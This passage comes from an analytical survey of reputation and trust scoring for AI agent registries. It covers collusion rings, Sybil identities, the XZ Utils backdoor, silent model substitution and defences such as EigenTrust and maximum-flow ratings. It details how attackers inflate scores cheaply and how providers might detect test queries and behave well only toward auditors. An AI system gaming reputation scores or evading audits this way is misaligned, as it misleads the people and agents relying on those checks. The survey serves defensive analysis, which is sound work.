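These results come from simulations in which attackers followed a few fixed patterns, and the tests of alternating conduct assumed honest ratings. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, criticise testing scorers against a list of attacks. They instead work out what a rational target would do at each level of reputation, which can expose strategies that nobody thought to list. Their method requires knowing what the target gains from each action, and readers of a public record usually lack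 that information.

Researchers also disagree about whether a long history of ratings is worth keeping. Dellarocas showed that feedback from the latest interval is enough when ratings contain no errors and everyone behaves rationally. Srivatsa and colleagues reply that real ratings do contain errors, and that a history stops a score from swinging with each one. The agent registries, with their sparse and doubtful ratings, look much more like the case Srivatsa and colleagues describe.

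### XZ Utils

A well-documented recent case of earning trust slowly and then abusing it involved people rather than software agents. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to it. During 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to change the code directly and began publishing new versions in 2023. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take over affected computers.

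Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions.

No scorer in this section would have given a useful warning about Jia Tan. The visible record was a long series of accepted contributions, and forgetting older evidence doesn't help when the first known failure is the catastrophe. The case combines a sudden turn with small honest deals before a large dishonest one, since Collin could check a small patch but users largely took a whole release on trust. Limiting Jia Tan to the kinds of tasks they had already done honestly wouldn't have prevented the attack, because their earlier releases had caused no alarm. Many honest volunteers have much the same history, so a scorer strict enough to reject Jia Tan would have rejected them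 too. Freund found the backdoor by investigating how the software behaved, and he had no reason to doubt its author.

### A new model behind an old name

An agent can also become untrustworthy without anyone intending it. Its developer may replace the underlying language model while the agent's name, registry number and ratings stay the same.

Whether an agent is still the same after its model changes depends on why one asks. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a persistent agent by its identity, memory and code, all of which can survive a change of model. This definition suits an owner who wants unfinished work to continue. A reader cares more about whether the agent will perform as well as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) points out that successfully moving an agent's stored information to a new model doesn't show that it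 will, and that someone has to measure what the agent does afterwards.

Ratings may be slow to reflect a drop in reliability. Suppose a target with 200 successes switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 70% of the time. If the failures arrive evenly, the Beta mean without forgetting stays at or above 0.8 for 394 more deals. If the rating retains only 95% of its past evidence at each deal, the mean falls below 0.8 after about 17 deals.

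Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that agents publish a version number and an expiry date with their claimed reliability, and that a version change should cancel earlier evidence. The proposal is an economic argument without new measurements. It would put honest developers at a disadvantage if a Beta scorer discarded everything at an upgrade, because a target that announced the upgrade would start again as a newcomer, while one that hid it would keep its score. Discounting the earlier evidence would be gentler. If the scorer kept a tenth of the weight of 200 successes, the target's score would still be 0.95, but five failures would be enough for a refusal.

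Neither rule works if the developer conceals the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this problem among companies that sell access to language models. A provider might bill for one model and run a cheaper one. It may also mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and send those to the model it bills for, so that it behaves well only towards testers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns against relying on specially constructed questions, because a dishonest provider could learn to spot them.

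Partial substitution is especially hard to see in ratings. If the advertised model handles 90% of jobs and succeeds in 98% of those, while a substitute handles the rest and succeeds in 70%, the overall success rate is still about 95%, which is too high for either Beta scorer to come close to refusing the target.

*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for signs of model substitution in the text itself. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, compared with that model's typical answers. Honest providers may run the same model with different settings, so a usable test must tolerate those differences. Other tests that tolerated the same range of settings had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests. The researchers evaluated the method on 143,955 responses from real services, 26 of which were honest services.

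Such tests need a known model for comparison, so readers can check much less when an agent adds its own instructions and tools or never names its model. They can still send it tasks whose answers they know, as Mittal suggests, but the agent could do well and later switch to a different model.

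## How do groups of colluding raters distort scores?

A *collusion ring* is a group of raters who coordinate to raise their own scores or lower those of others. Its members may be separate parties or Sybil identities controlled by one party. The ring can invent good ratings, unlike slow-burn manipulators, who earn theirs before abusing them. The damage depends heavily on how a scorer decides which raters to believe, so the same ring can lead honest readers who use different methods to opposite verdicts.

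### Praise, slander and spies

In the simplest ring, members give one another good ratings. Suppose an agent has cheated all ten outsiders it dealt with, and four other members each give it 15 good ratings. Its share of positive ratings is 60/70, or 0.86, and its Beta mean is 0.85, so a reader with a threshold of 0.8 accepts it. If no outsider trusts any member, EigenTrust gives the agent zero because no trust from the seed set reaches the ring. A personal scorer that ignores strangers' ratings leaves it at a neutral 0.50.

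A ring can also attack a rival. If an honest agent has 40 good ratings and the ring adds 20 bad ones, the agent's share of good ratings falls to 0.67 and its Beta mean to 0.66. EigenTrust counts a negative opinion as zero, so the bad ratings have no direct effect. They don't affect a personal scorer either, as long as the ring's members are strangers to the reader.

In the third kind of ring, some members, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, serve outsiders well and use the credit they earn to support bad members. Suppose the four members who praised the cheat are spies with many satisfied customers. The share and the Beta mean don't change, because neither depends on who wrote the ratings. But trust now flows from the customers to the spies and on to the cheat, so EigenTrust gives the cheat a positive score.

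A personal scorer can do even worse. Under Jøsang and Ismail's discount, a reader who has had five good dealings with one spy counts each of that spy's ratings as 0.625 of a rating, so the spy's 15 ratings count as 9.4. If the reader doesn't know the ten victims, their complaints get zero weight, and the cheat's Beta mean is 0.91.

| Attack | Share positive | Beta mean | EigenTrust | Personal scorer |
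|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members praise a cheat | 0.86 | 0.85 | zero | 0.50 |
| Members slander an honest rival | 0.67 | 0.66 | no direct effect | no effect |
| Spies praise a cheat | 0.86 | 0.85 | above zero | 0.91 for a spy's customer |

Rings also keep hold of any trust that reaches them. Let F be the trust that outsiders pass to the ring, which is each outsider's score times the fraction of its trust that it places in members. If members trust only one another and none is a seed, EigenTrust gives the ring a total of

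T = (1 − a)F / a

where a is the probability of jumping back to the seed set. With a at 0.1, the ring holds 9F. A group that passed all its trust back to outsiders would hold only 0.9F.

Konorski's *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* studies a mathematical model in which agents meet at random and a central service averages their ratings, weighting each rater by its current trust score. If dishonest agents are a minority and can't recognise one another, honest agents can prevent them from getting higher trust scores than the honest agents have. If the dishonest agents collude, they can always find a way to get higher scores, however few they are.

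Suppose a quarter of all agents form a ring whose members rate one another 1 and every honest agent 0, while honest agents serve everyone fully and rate accurately. An honest agent then averages 0.75. A ring member that gives outsiders a fraction y of full service averages 0.25 + 0.75y, which is higher than 0.75 when y exceeds two thirds. Once ring members score higher, their ratings carry more weight than honest agents' ratings, which helps the ring keep its lead. A smaller ring has to serve outsiders better to get ahead. If the ring included only one agent in ten, its members would have to give outsiders more than about 89% of full service.

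### EigenTrust under simulated attack

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated file-sharing networks with about 60 honest peers, including three seeds, and a varying number of malicious peers. Each malicious peer connected to the ten best-connected peers when it joined, which put it in a good position to do harm. Honest peers also sent out a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

In one test, each malicious peer sent only bad files and placed all its trust in the next malicious peer, forming a closed loop. When these peers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Malicious peers acting alone did about as well, so forming a loop gained them almost nothing. Without the seeds, however, the loop greatly raised its members' scores.

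The ring did better when its members sometimes sent good files. With 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, bad downloads peaked at 28% when members sent good files half the time. If they sent bad files more often than that, they eventually lost the trust of the peers who downloaded from them, because EigenTrust subtracts bad downloads from good ones.

Colluding peers spread even more bad files for the same effort when some of them acted as spies, sending only good files and giving all their trust to other malicious peers that sent only bad ones. In a network of 63 honest and 40 malicious peers, this strategy produced around 5,000 bad downloads for about 500 good uploads, compared with about 2,500 when every malicious peer mixed good and bad files. EigenTrust still reduced bad downloads in every mixture of malicious peers that the researchers tried, but it could not identify the spies because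 their own files were always good.

These tests gave EigenTrust two advantages that an open registry may lack. The seeds were honest by design, and the simulation assumed that the peers computing the scores did so correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a ring containing more than 40% of the peers could corrupt that computation, which relies on majority votes.

### Suspected rings on Maze

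In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007) studied a month of activity in early 2005 on Maze, a file-sharing network built at Peking University. Maze logged all transfers centrally, giving them a complete record that researchers rarely have for a real network. The data covered more than 161,000 users and 32 million transfers.

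The file-sharing system Maze gave users 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and deducted at most one point for each megabyte they downloaded. High scores earned users faster downloads and a place on a public list of top contributors. Two users could therefore both gain by sending each other files that neither needed. One user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.

The researchers built four detectors. The first flagged repeated uploads of the same content. The second flagged the 73 pairs of users, out of about 28,000, whose uploads to each other exceeded their uploads to everyone else. The third flagged uploaders whose downloaders were mostly multiple accounts on the same few machines, and the fourth flagged users who sent most of their uploads to a single machine.

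They then ran EigenTrust on the same log, with ten well-known members of the Maze forum as seeds and the parameter a set to 0.1. Each download counted as trust in the uploader, in proportion to its size. Among the 9,568 users who had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes, the scores fell into two bands. For similar amounts of uploading, scores in the upper band were about a thousand times higher. Many of the 14 suspected colluders were in the upper band, and they were not concentrated in the lower one.

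One of these was a user the researchers call Larry. He had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to suspected partners. But a seed called Ted had downloaded 734 kilobytes from him. Without that download, Larry would have ranked 1,905th instead of 334th, and his score would have been about an eighth as high.

The EigenTrust formula explains why such a small file mattered. Ted uploaded a huge amount but downloaded only 124 megabytes, so Larry's file made up 0.59% of his downloads. As one of ten seeds, Ted received at least 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, of the network's trust. He therefore passed Larry at least 0.9 × 0.0059 × 0.01, or about 0.00005, which accounts for most of Larry's increase. A ring can therefore raise its EigenTrust score by giving one good file to a seed that downloads little.

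The fourth detector separated the users better. All 14 suspected colluders sent an unusually large share of their uploads to one machine, while two apparently honest users from the lower EigenTrust band did not. That comparison is partly circular because this detector had helped identify the suspects. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell which accounts shared a machine, and public agent registries don't record machines.

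### Weighting votes by agreement on Credence

Credence, a system for judging files on the Gnutella network, did without seeds. Its users voted on whether files matched their descriptions, and each user's software weighted other people's votes by how well they agreed with that user's own. Walsh and Sirer, in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, give the weight as

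θ = (p − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where a and b are the shares of files that each of two users approved, counting only files that both voted on, and p is the share that both approved. Suppose two users both voted on ten files, each approved six, and five of those were the same. Then θ is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.24, or 0.58. A user who votes at random gets a weight near zero. One who always votes the opposite way gets −1, so the software reverses that user's votes and learns from them anyway.

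In Credence, colluding raters gain no weight by agreeing with one another, because a rater's weight depends on agreement with the user who is reading the scores. But when two users have voted on too few of the same files, Credence multiplies the weights along a chain of users who connect them, so a colluder who votes honestly could still vouch for a liar. Walsh and Sirer designed an audit for such claims but had not yet added it to the software.

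Walsh and Sirer collected 39,761 votes from more than 1,200 users over nine months. About 3% of users contradicted everyone they could be compared with, and another 10% disagreed with the rest of the network more often than they agreed. More than half of that 10% belonged to one cluster whose members voted alike. Walsh and Sirer call these users attackers but note that the data can't prove bad intent. Some may have misunderstood the voting or had a different idea of what counts as a fake.

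In a test on live Gnutella searches, Credence users in the main cluster could identify 75% of the decoys they encountered. Nobody had voted on the other 25%. False votes did little harm in this test, and the lack of votes was a bigger problem.

The strongest attack that Walsh and Sirer considered was to vote honestly on many files and lie about a few. Each user's software then trusted the attacker if the honest votes had helped that user more than the lies had harmed them, so honest users of the same scorer can disagree about the same attacker.

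Credence addressed a fairly objective question, whether a file matches its description. When ratings depend on taste, low agreement between users is much weaker evidence of dishonesty. The method also needs raters who have judged the same things, which is rare in the agent registries, where most agents have only one rater.

### Looking for unusually strong support

Another approach looks for raters who support each other too often. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which many language models, called nodes, answer the same question and then rank one another's answers. For each pair of nodes, the system calculates

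c = (times node i ranked node j in the top half) / (rounds in which both took part)

With N nodes and random rankings, c should be about N / (2(N − 1)). The system sets a threshold τ, typically 1.2 times that value, and reduces the weight w of support above it:

adjusted weight = w × exp(−λ × max(0, c − τ))

The penalty λ is typically between 10 and 20. In a group of 35 nodes, the size that Larin and colleagues tested, one node is expected to rank another in the top half 51% of the time, and the penalty applies above a threshold of 62%. If the node does so 90% of the time, the weight falls to 6% of its original value when λ is 10, and to 0.4% when λ is 20. At 70%, it falls to 44% and 19%, respectively. Colluding nodes that know the threshold can avoid the penalty by ranking each other in the top half 61% of the time.

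Larin and colleagues report that rings couldn't make a profit in their simulations when λ was above 10 and joining cost far more than taking part. However, their revenue formula leaves out the threshold, so it penalises all support. With λ at 10, even the ordinary support level of 0.51 would reduce the revenue from a pair of nodes to less than 1% of normal. The formula therefore makes collusion look less profitable than it would be under the defence they describe.

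Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose AgentRank-UC in *Internet 3.0*. It calculates two EigenTrust-like scores for each agent. The usage score x reflects how often other agents call the agent, and the competence score y also reflects how well those calls went. The final score is proportional to xᵖy¹⁻ᵖ, where p lies between 0 and 1, so an agent needs high scores on both to rank highly.

In a simulated marketplace, a ring of 5 to 10 mediocre agents mostly called one another. After 36 rounds, a ranking by usage alone gave the ring the most weight, and AgentRank-UC gave it substantially less. A ranking by competence alone also resisted the ring. The test covered only part of the threat, because members inflated the number of calls but reported their outcomes truthfully. A real ring could also report every call as a success.

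Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove an upper limit on a ring's share of the total score, but the limit can be very loose. Suppose 10 of 100 agents collude and hold 10% of the competence score. If p is 0.5, all agents start with equal trust, and the chance of following calls rather than jumping back is 85%, the limit is 89% of the total score. The proof also assumes that extra calls within the ring don't change the table of competence links, even though the formula for that table multiplies competence by the number of calls.

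### Honest partners who look like a ring

The main objection to all these detectors is that honest agents may have good reasons to deal mostly with one another. Two programs in the same supply chain might exchange thousands of jobs a day and rarely work for anyone else.

In Maze, EigenTrust placed a user called Wayne in the lower band, although he showed none of the synchronised activity that marked the suspected colluders. He had served 722 others on 614 different machines, but most of his customers were at his own university. Its users downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside and sent only 172 gigabytes back, so little trust reached them or Wayne. Lian and colleagues concluded that outsiders might fairly treat him with suspicion, while people at his university should not. That distinction needs a personal score, because a global score gives everyone the same rating of Wayne.

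Ted, the seed who helped Larry, also looked suspicious at first. The search for repeated content found him at the centre of eight links full of duplicate files, a pattern that elsewhere suggested one person with several accounts. But he was the month's biggest uploader, and his customers' network addresses had little in common, so the researchers judged him probably honest.

Fortytwo's formula has a related problem because it doesn't distinguish favouritism from quality. If a node gives excellent answers and belongs in the top half 90% of the time, every accurate rater will exceed the threshold, even though the threshold allows 20% more support than expected. A fairer test would compare each rater's support for a node with other raters' support for the same node.

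The AgentRank-UC paper suggests investigating suspicious groups instead of penalising them automatically. It proposes auditing 1% to 5% of the links between agents in each reporting period, and asking agents to confirm how many calls they received. Confirmation helps against a caller who invents dealings with a stranger, but it is useless within a ring because both sides will confirm the same false number. An audit that demands evidence of the work itself could clear honest partners, though it would cost more and might reveal private business.

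### Can disagreement between scorers reveal a ring?

When members praise a cheat, its Beta mean is high and its EigenTrust score is zero, so a large gap between the two might be a useful warning. None of these studies tested this directly, but the Maze results are discouraging. Comparing uploads with EigenTrust scores would have flagged Wayne, who had uploaded a lot but had a low score, and missed Larry, who did well on both.

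Similarly, in AgentRank-UC's simulation, the colluding ring had high usage and mediocre competence, but so did a class of agents that were merely popular, so a gap between the two scores couldn't distinguish the two groups. Scorers can also disagree because an agent is new, has recently improved or serves a small community, and those causes may be much more common than collusion.

Agreement between scores also doesn't rule out a ring of colluding raters. If spies praise a cheat, the share of positive ratings, the Beta mean and the personal score of a spy's customer are all above 0.8, so that customer could check all three and find no reason to worry.

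Comparing groups of raters may be more informative than comparing scorers. In the spy example, four closely linked raters report 60 successes, while ten unconnected customers report ten failures. This split is visible in the record even when the scores agree. Honest partners would usually get good reports from outsiders too, if outsiders had rated them. But the slandered rival has a similar split, with 20 bad ratings from a tight group and 40 good ones from everyone else. The split shows that the two groups disagree, but a reader needs a trial job or other outside evidence to find out which one to believe.

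## What does it cost to resist fake identities, and who pays?

A collusion ring is easy to assemble when one party can create all the members itself. Limiting each party to one identity would prevent this, but every known way to enforce that limit in an open network imposes some burden. Honest agents usually bear part of it by paying fees, spending computing time, giving up privacy or losing useful evidence that their scorers have to ignore.

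### Why a program can't tell one party from many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a program could know that two strangers on a network are different parties. The program receives only messages, and one machine can send messages under two names as easily as two machines can. The program can ask an authority it trusts, run its own tests, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones.

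A useful test has to require something that one party couldn't supply twice. In one of Douceur's examples, the program sends each identity a random number, and the identity must find other numbers that, when combined with it and run through a scrambling function, give a result ending in a set number of zeros. Trial and error is the only way to solve this puzzle. Each extra zero doubles the work, while checking an answer takes a single calculation. A party with a hundred identities has to solve a hundred puzzles in the time allowed for one.

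But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so a party with a hundred times that machine's computing power can still pass as a hundred identities. The program also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one ordinary machine can solve puzzles one after another, each under a new name, and gain any number of identities.

Letting other identities vouch for strangers makes it easier to get fake identities accepted. Suppose 1,000 honest programs test strangers at times of their own choosing, and each also accepts any identity that ten others vouch for. An attacker can divide the programs into a hundred groups of ten and approach the groups one at a time, using a different name for each. Everyone then accepts all hundred identities, though the attacker has no more computing power than anybody else. Once the attacker controls ten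 accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that, in practice, large networks can't prevent fake-identity attacks without a central authority. Without one, all parties would need nearly equal resources and would have to test identities at the same time across the whole network. The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that hand out those addresses.

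How serious this is for AI agents depends on who governs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A company can issue identities to its own agents, and a group of companies can agree on who issues them. Public agent registries are open environments, so Douceur's problem applies to them in full.

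### What newcomers pay when names are free

When people can discard a bad name and take a new one, every new name is suspect. Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a simple model in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* to work out how much honest newcomers lose as a result. Each round pairs the players at random. If both behave well, each gains 1. A player who cheats a well-behaved partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains or loses. Everyone can see what each name has done, and in every round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

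Players with permanent names can keep one another honest by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can freely take new names, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers have to fare worse than players with good records. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by behaving well even though established players sometimes cheat them.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players then have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, which is just enough that a player loses as much by starting over as they gain by cheating once. Each time a newcomer is cheated, they lose 2 compared with fair treatment and the established player gains 1, so together they lose 1. Over an average stay of ten rounds, the average player loses about half the value of one honest dealing, or 5% of the total.

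In practice, dues are usually milder. Friedman and Resnick describe people trading cards for the game Magic, where the partner without a reputation had to send the card first. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. In the postcard experiment, buyers were willing to pay roughly 8% more when the dealer sold under his established name, and that difference was his dues for selling under a new one.

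A more selective rule would distrust newcomers only in the round after someone cheated, since only then could a newcomer be a cheat using a new name. But in a large population, someone presses the wrong key or loses a connection in almost every round, which looks like cheating, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable set of rules can do much better than dues. Their model makes the favorable assumption that players have a complete and accurate history of every name.

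### Why treating all identities alike leaves scorers open to attack

Dues discourage a party from swapping one name for another, but an attacker may also run many names at once. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large family of scorers, called symmetric scorers, can't resist this. Their scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which identity is which, so if two agents swapped all the ratings they had given and received, their scores would swap too. The share of positive ratings and the Beta mean are symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if it divides the starting trust equally among all identities.

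In the proof, an attacker copies the whole record. Suppose the record contains 50 agents and the attacker is one of the worst. It creates 50 new identities and reproduces all the ratings among them. The two halves of the record are now identical, so a symmetric scorer has to give the copy of the best agent the same score as the original. The attacker owns that copy, so it has moved from near the bottom to joint first place. The only symmetric scorers that resist this attack are trivial ones, such as a scorer that gives every agent the same score and so leaves nothing to gain.

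Copying defeats every symmetric scorer, including any not yet invented, though much simpler attacks are enough against most of them. A public record gives the attacker everything it needs to copy. At the fees Xiong and colleagues found, reproducing all of the roughly 122,800 feedback entries on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of setting up the accounts. The lecture course *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric scorer can fully protect its rankings even from an attacker limited to one extra identity.

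The theorem doesn't apply to a scorer that measures trust starting from the reader. The copied half includes a copy of the reader, but the real reader knows which of the two it is. If trust spreads only outward from the reader's own dealings, and no honest agent has dealt with the copies, the copies receive no trust.

A shared seed set also breaks the symmetry and lets everyone use one global score. But somebody has to choose the seeds and every reader has to accept the choice, which amounts to a central authority. Readers who don't accept a common authority need personal scores, so they can't resist fake identities without some divergence. If they used a single score without seeds, they would agree, but one copying attack would fool them all.

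### Maximum flow

Starting from the reader isn't enough by itself to resist fake identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of PageRank, the web-ranking method that EigenTrust resembles. Even when PageRank starts from a single reader, an attacker can gain by adding one fake identity and recording huge dealings with it in both directions. Trust that reaches the pair then circulates between them, much as it did in the rings that EigenTrust struggled with.

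Maximum flow prevents this kind of inflation. It treats each dealing as a pipe, with larger dealings making wider pipes. A target's score is the most water that can flow from the reader to the target at once. If the pipes from honest agents to the attacker can carry 5 units in total, none of the attacker's fake identities can score more than 5, however many the attacker creates and however it connects them.

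Maximum flow protects scores better than ranks. Suppose the attacker has a score of 5 and a rival has 7, with 5 of that flowing through the attacker. If the attacker withdraws its support, the rival drops to 2 and the attacker overtakes it. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as safe for scores but not for ranks. Stannat and colleagues call it safe for both, because they consider only how high the fake identities can score.

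They also point out a more serious weakness, which is that each fake identity can score as high as its owner. An attacker with a score of 5 can therefore have a hundred identities that all score 5. If readers are willing to risk $5 on anyone with that score, the attacker can cheat them out of $500 with a reputation worth $5.

### Anduin

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used maximum flow to rate services that software agents buy. They did this work at Circle, which stands to gain if payment records prove useful because it issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use most for these purchases. They collected 66 million payments, totaling $6.1 million, that buyers made through x402 between late March and late August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

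This record contains no ratings. The readers are buyers, the targets are service providers, and Anduin treats each payment as a sign of confidence. For a given buyer, it starts with the providers the buyer has paid in the past 90 days. It then finds co-users, meaning other buyers who have paid at least one of those providers, and rates the providers that the co-users have paid but the buyer hasn't.

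In the paper's example, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid that provider $8 and has also paid $8 to a new provider, the candidate. Another co-user has paid each of them $1. Ramji and colleagues calculate the candidate's rating in three ways:

- Plain maximum flow gives 4, because only $4 leaves the buyer, however much the co-users could pass on.
- The summed rating gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's $4. The larger co-user can pass on all 4 and the smaller one can pass on 1, so the total is 5.
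- The amplified rating also counts the buyer's $4 once for each of the two co-users, but puts the resulting 8 in a common pool. The larger co-user can pass on the whole pool, so the rating is 8.

The changes to plain maximum flow are meant to make the ratings more useful. Many candidates reach the ceiling set by the buyer's own spending, and the plain version gave tied ratings for 78% of the buyers in the test.

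All three ratings limit what fake buyers can achieve. Suppose an attacker wants to promote a provider that it owns and that no honest buyer has paid. Every route to that provider has to pass through a fake buyer, and a fake buyer counts as a co-user only if it has paid a provider that the real buyer knows. Ramji and colleagues proved that the attacker's rating can't exceed the total it pays to these outside providers, no matter how many fake buyers it creates, so a rating of 8 costs at least $8. The fake buyers' payments to the attacker's own provider cost only network fees, because the attacker gets the money back.

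### How much protection the payments buy

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers. They calculated each rating from payments up to 21 June 2026 and checked whether the top-ranked provider was the next new one the buyer paid. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or among the top 25, for all 813 buyers. The table compares Anduin's ratings with a common similarity rule, which counts how many co-users have paid a provider.

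| Method | First choice correct | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about 23 times as expensive to defeat as the similarity rule, and their accuracy differs by about three buyers out of 813. Both do far better than chance, since the average buyer had 381 providers to choose from. The amplified rating costs the most to defeat because it raises the scores of honest providers with several co-users, while the attacker's score still can't exceed what the attacker spends.

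Whether $8,259 would deter an attacker depends on what first place is worth. It is 20% of the $41,331 that these buyers spent in 90 days. But an attacker could target only the biggest buyer, which spent $12,612. Taking first place for that buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of its spending, because the attacker only has to beat the best honest provider's rating for that buyer, and that rating isn't necessarily high when the buyer spends a lot. The similarity rule is still far worse, since taking first place for the same buyer under that rule costs $1.86.

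Once the fake buyers have paid the outside providers, those payments support every provider that the fake buyers later pay. An attacker could therefore put ten of its own services at the top of the list for little more than the price of one. Stannat and colleagues found this weakness in maximum flow generally. The calculation also overstates the attacker's cost if the attacker needs the services it buys or can resell them, because it counts the payments as a total loss.

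The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no provider that the buyer already knows. Suppose the buyer has spent $100 with a provider that the attacker secretly owns. One fake buyer can pay $100 to that provider and $100 to the service the attacker wants to promote. Both payments return to the attacker, and the promoted service gets a rating of 100 for two network fees, or about 3.4 cents at the average fee that Ramji and colleagues used. If the real buyer had spent only a cent with that provider, the same payments would gain the attacker almost nothing. The danger therefore comes from a provider that does a lot of honest business before turning dishonest.

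A single payment also doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied, and 51.1% of buyer–provider pairs in the test data had only one payment. A customer who paid once and got nothing looks the same as a delighted one who needed the service only once, and both raise the provider's rating. The accuracy test doesn't separate them either, because it checks whom a buyer paid next, not whether the purchase turned out well. Counting the different days on which a buyer paid a provider might help, since cheated customers seldom come back. Doing so raised the amplified rating's accuracy to 25.5%. It would also force an attacker to wait, but Ramji and colleagues left it out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't put a dollar price on waiting.

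The 813 buyers are a small and unusually active group. The 90-day record contained 136,646 buyers, but only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, and only 813 of those first paid an established provider that was new to them. The results are weak evidence about how well Anduin would serve everyone else.

Honest buyers with a payment history pay nothing extra for this protection, and the attacker's spending goes to honest providers. Newcomers are at a disadvantage. A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known providers, so it gets no ratings until it makes its first purchase. A new provider stays unrated until a co-user risks buying from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, but somebody would again have to decide who belongs on it.

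### Charging for each identity

In Friedman and Resnick's model, an entry fee for each identity can replace the dues, so that nobody has to cheat newcomers to deter cheating. If the operator shares the fees equally among the participants, an honest player who stays for an average length of time gets the money back, but one who stays only briefly doesn't.

A fee also weighs more heavily on the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating once brings an extra gain of 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to offset that gain for a rich player. But a poor player expects to gain only 10 from playing honestly for the whole stay, so a fee that high keeps poor players out. If the fee is low enough for them to afford, rich players can cheat and pay it again.

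Honest agents eventually get a refundable deposit back, but as Friedman and Resnick note, a central authority has to decide who loses their deposit. Without one, the attacker gets its deposits back too and loses only the interest. At 5% a year, holding $10 for a month costs about four cents, so a hundred fake identities would cost about $4. An honest agent with little capital might find it harder to tie up $10 than the attacker does to tie up $1,000.

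Computing puzzles require work instead of money. Honest participants have to do that work too, and unlike a fee, it can't be refunded or given to someone else. Gupta, Saia and Young have studied defences in which the honest participants' work grows more slowly than the attacker's. One way to achieve this is to make the puzzle harder as more identities arrive. Suppose the first arrival in an hour does one unit of work, the second does two, and so on. An attacker that brings in 100 identities does 5,050 units, and an honest agent that arrives next does 101. If the attacker brings in 1,000, its work rises about a hundredfold, to 500,500 units, while the honest agent's rises about tenfold, to 1,001. The attacker does far more work in total, but an honest agent that arrives during an attack still does much more than one that arrives on a quiet day.

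### Proving that someone is a separate person

An authority could instead address the problem directly by giving each person a single credential. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice somebody has to check people manually or in person, which can be slow and expensive in a large system. The authority also has to detect and cancel lost or stolen credentials. An attacker could still pay real people for the use of their credentials, and a fake identity would then cost whatever those people will accept.

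Such a credential needn't reveal its owner's name. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic method they compare to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The person writes a new pseudonym on a sheet and seals it inside. The authority checks who the person is, confirms that they haven't already had a pseudonym for that community, and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, so the pseudonym is valid although the authority has never seen it. But if the person starts using it immediately, the authority could guess whose it is from the timing. In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) examines a similar arrangement as a way to curb abuse in online communities.

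Once most people have such a credential, readers have good reason to distrust anyone without one. This disadvantages people who can't prove who they are or would rather not, even if they have done nothing wrong.

Limiting each person to one software agent would be too strict, because one person may have good reasons to run hundreds. The credential therefore has to connect each agent to whoever is responsible for it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a verifiable link between an agent's code, its responsible user and a blockchain identity. A reader could then count all of one user's agents as a single rater, although the links might expose how that user's business works. Even a perfect credential would identify who is behind a service without showing whether the service is any good, as Ramji and colleagues point out.

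### Paying with lost information

A scorer can also let anyone in but give unproven raters very little influence. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, designed a method that predicts how much a reader will like something and adjusts the prediction as ratings arrive. When the reader later rates the item, the method checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to the reader's rating or further from it.

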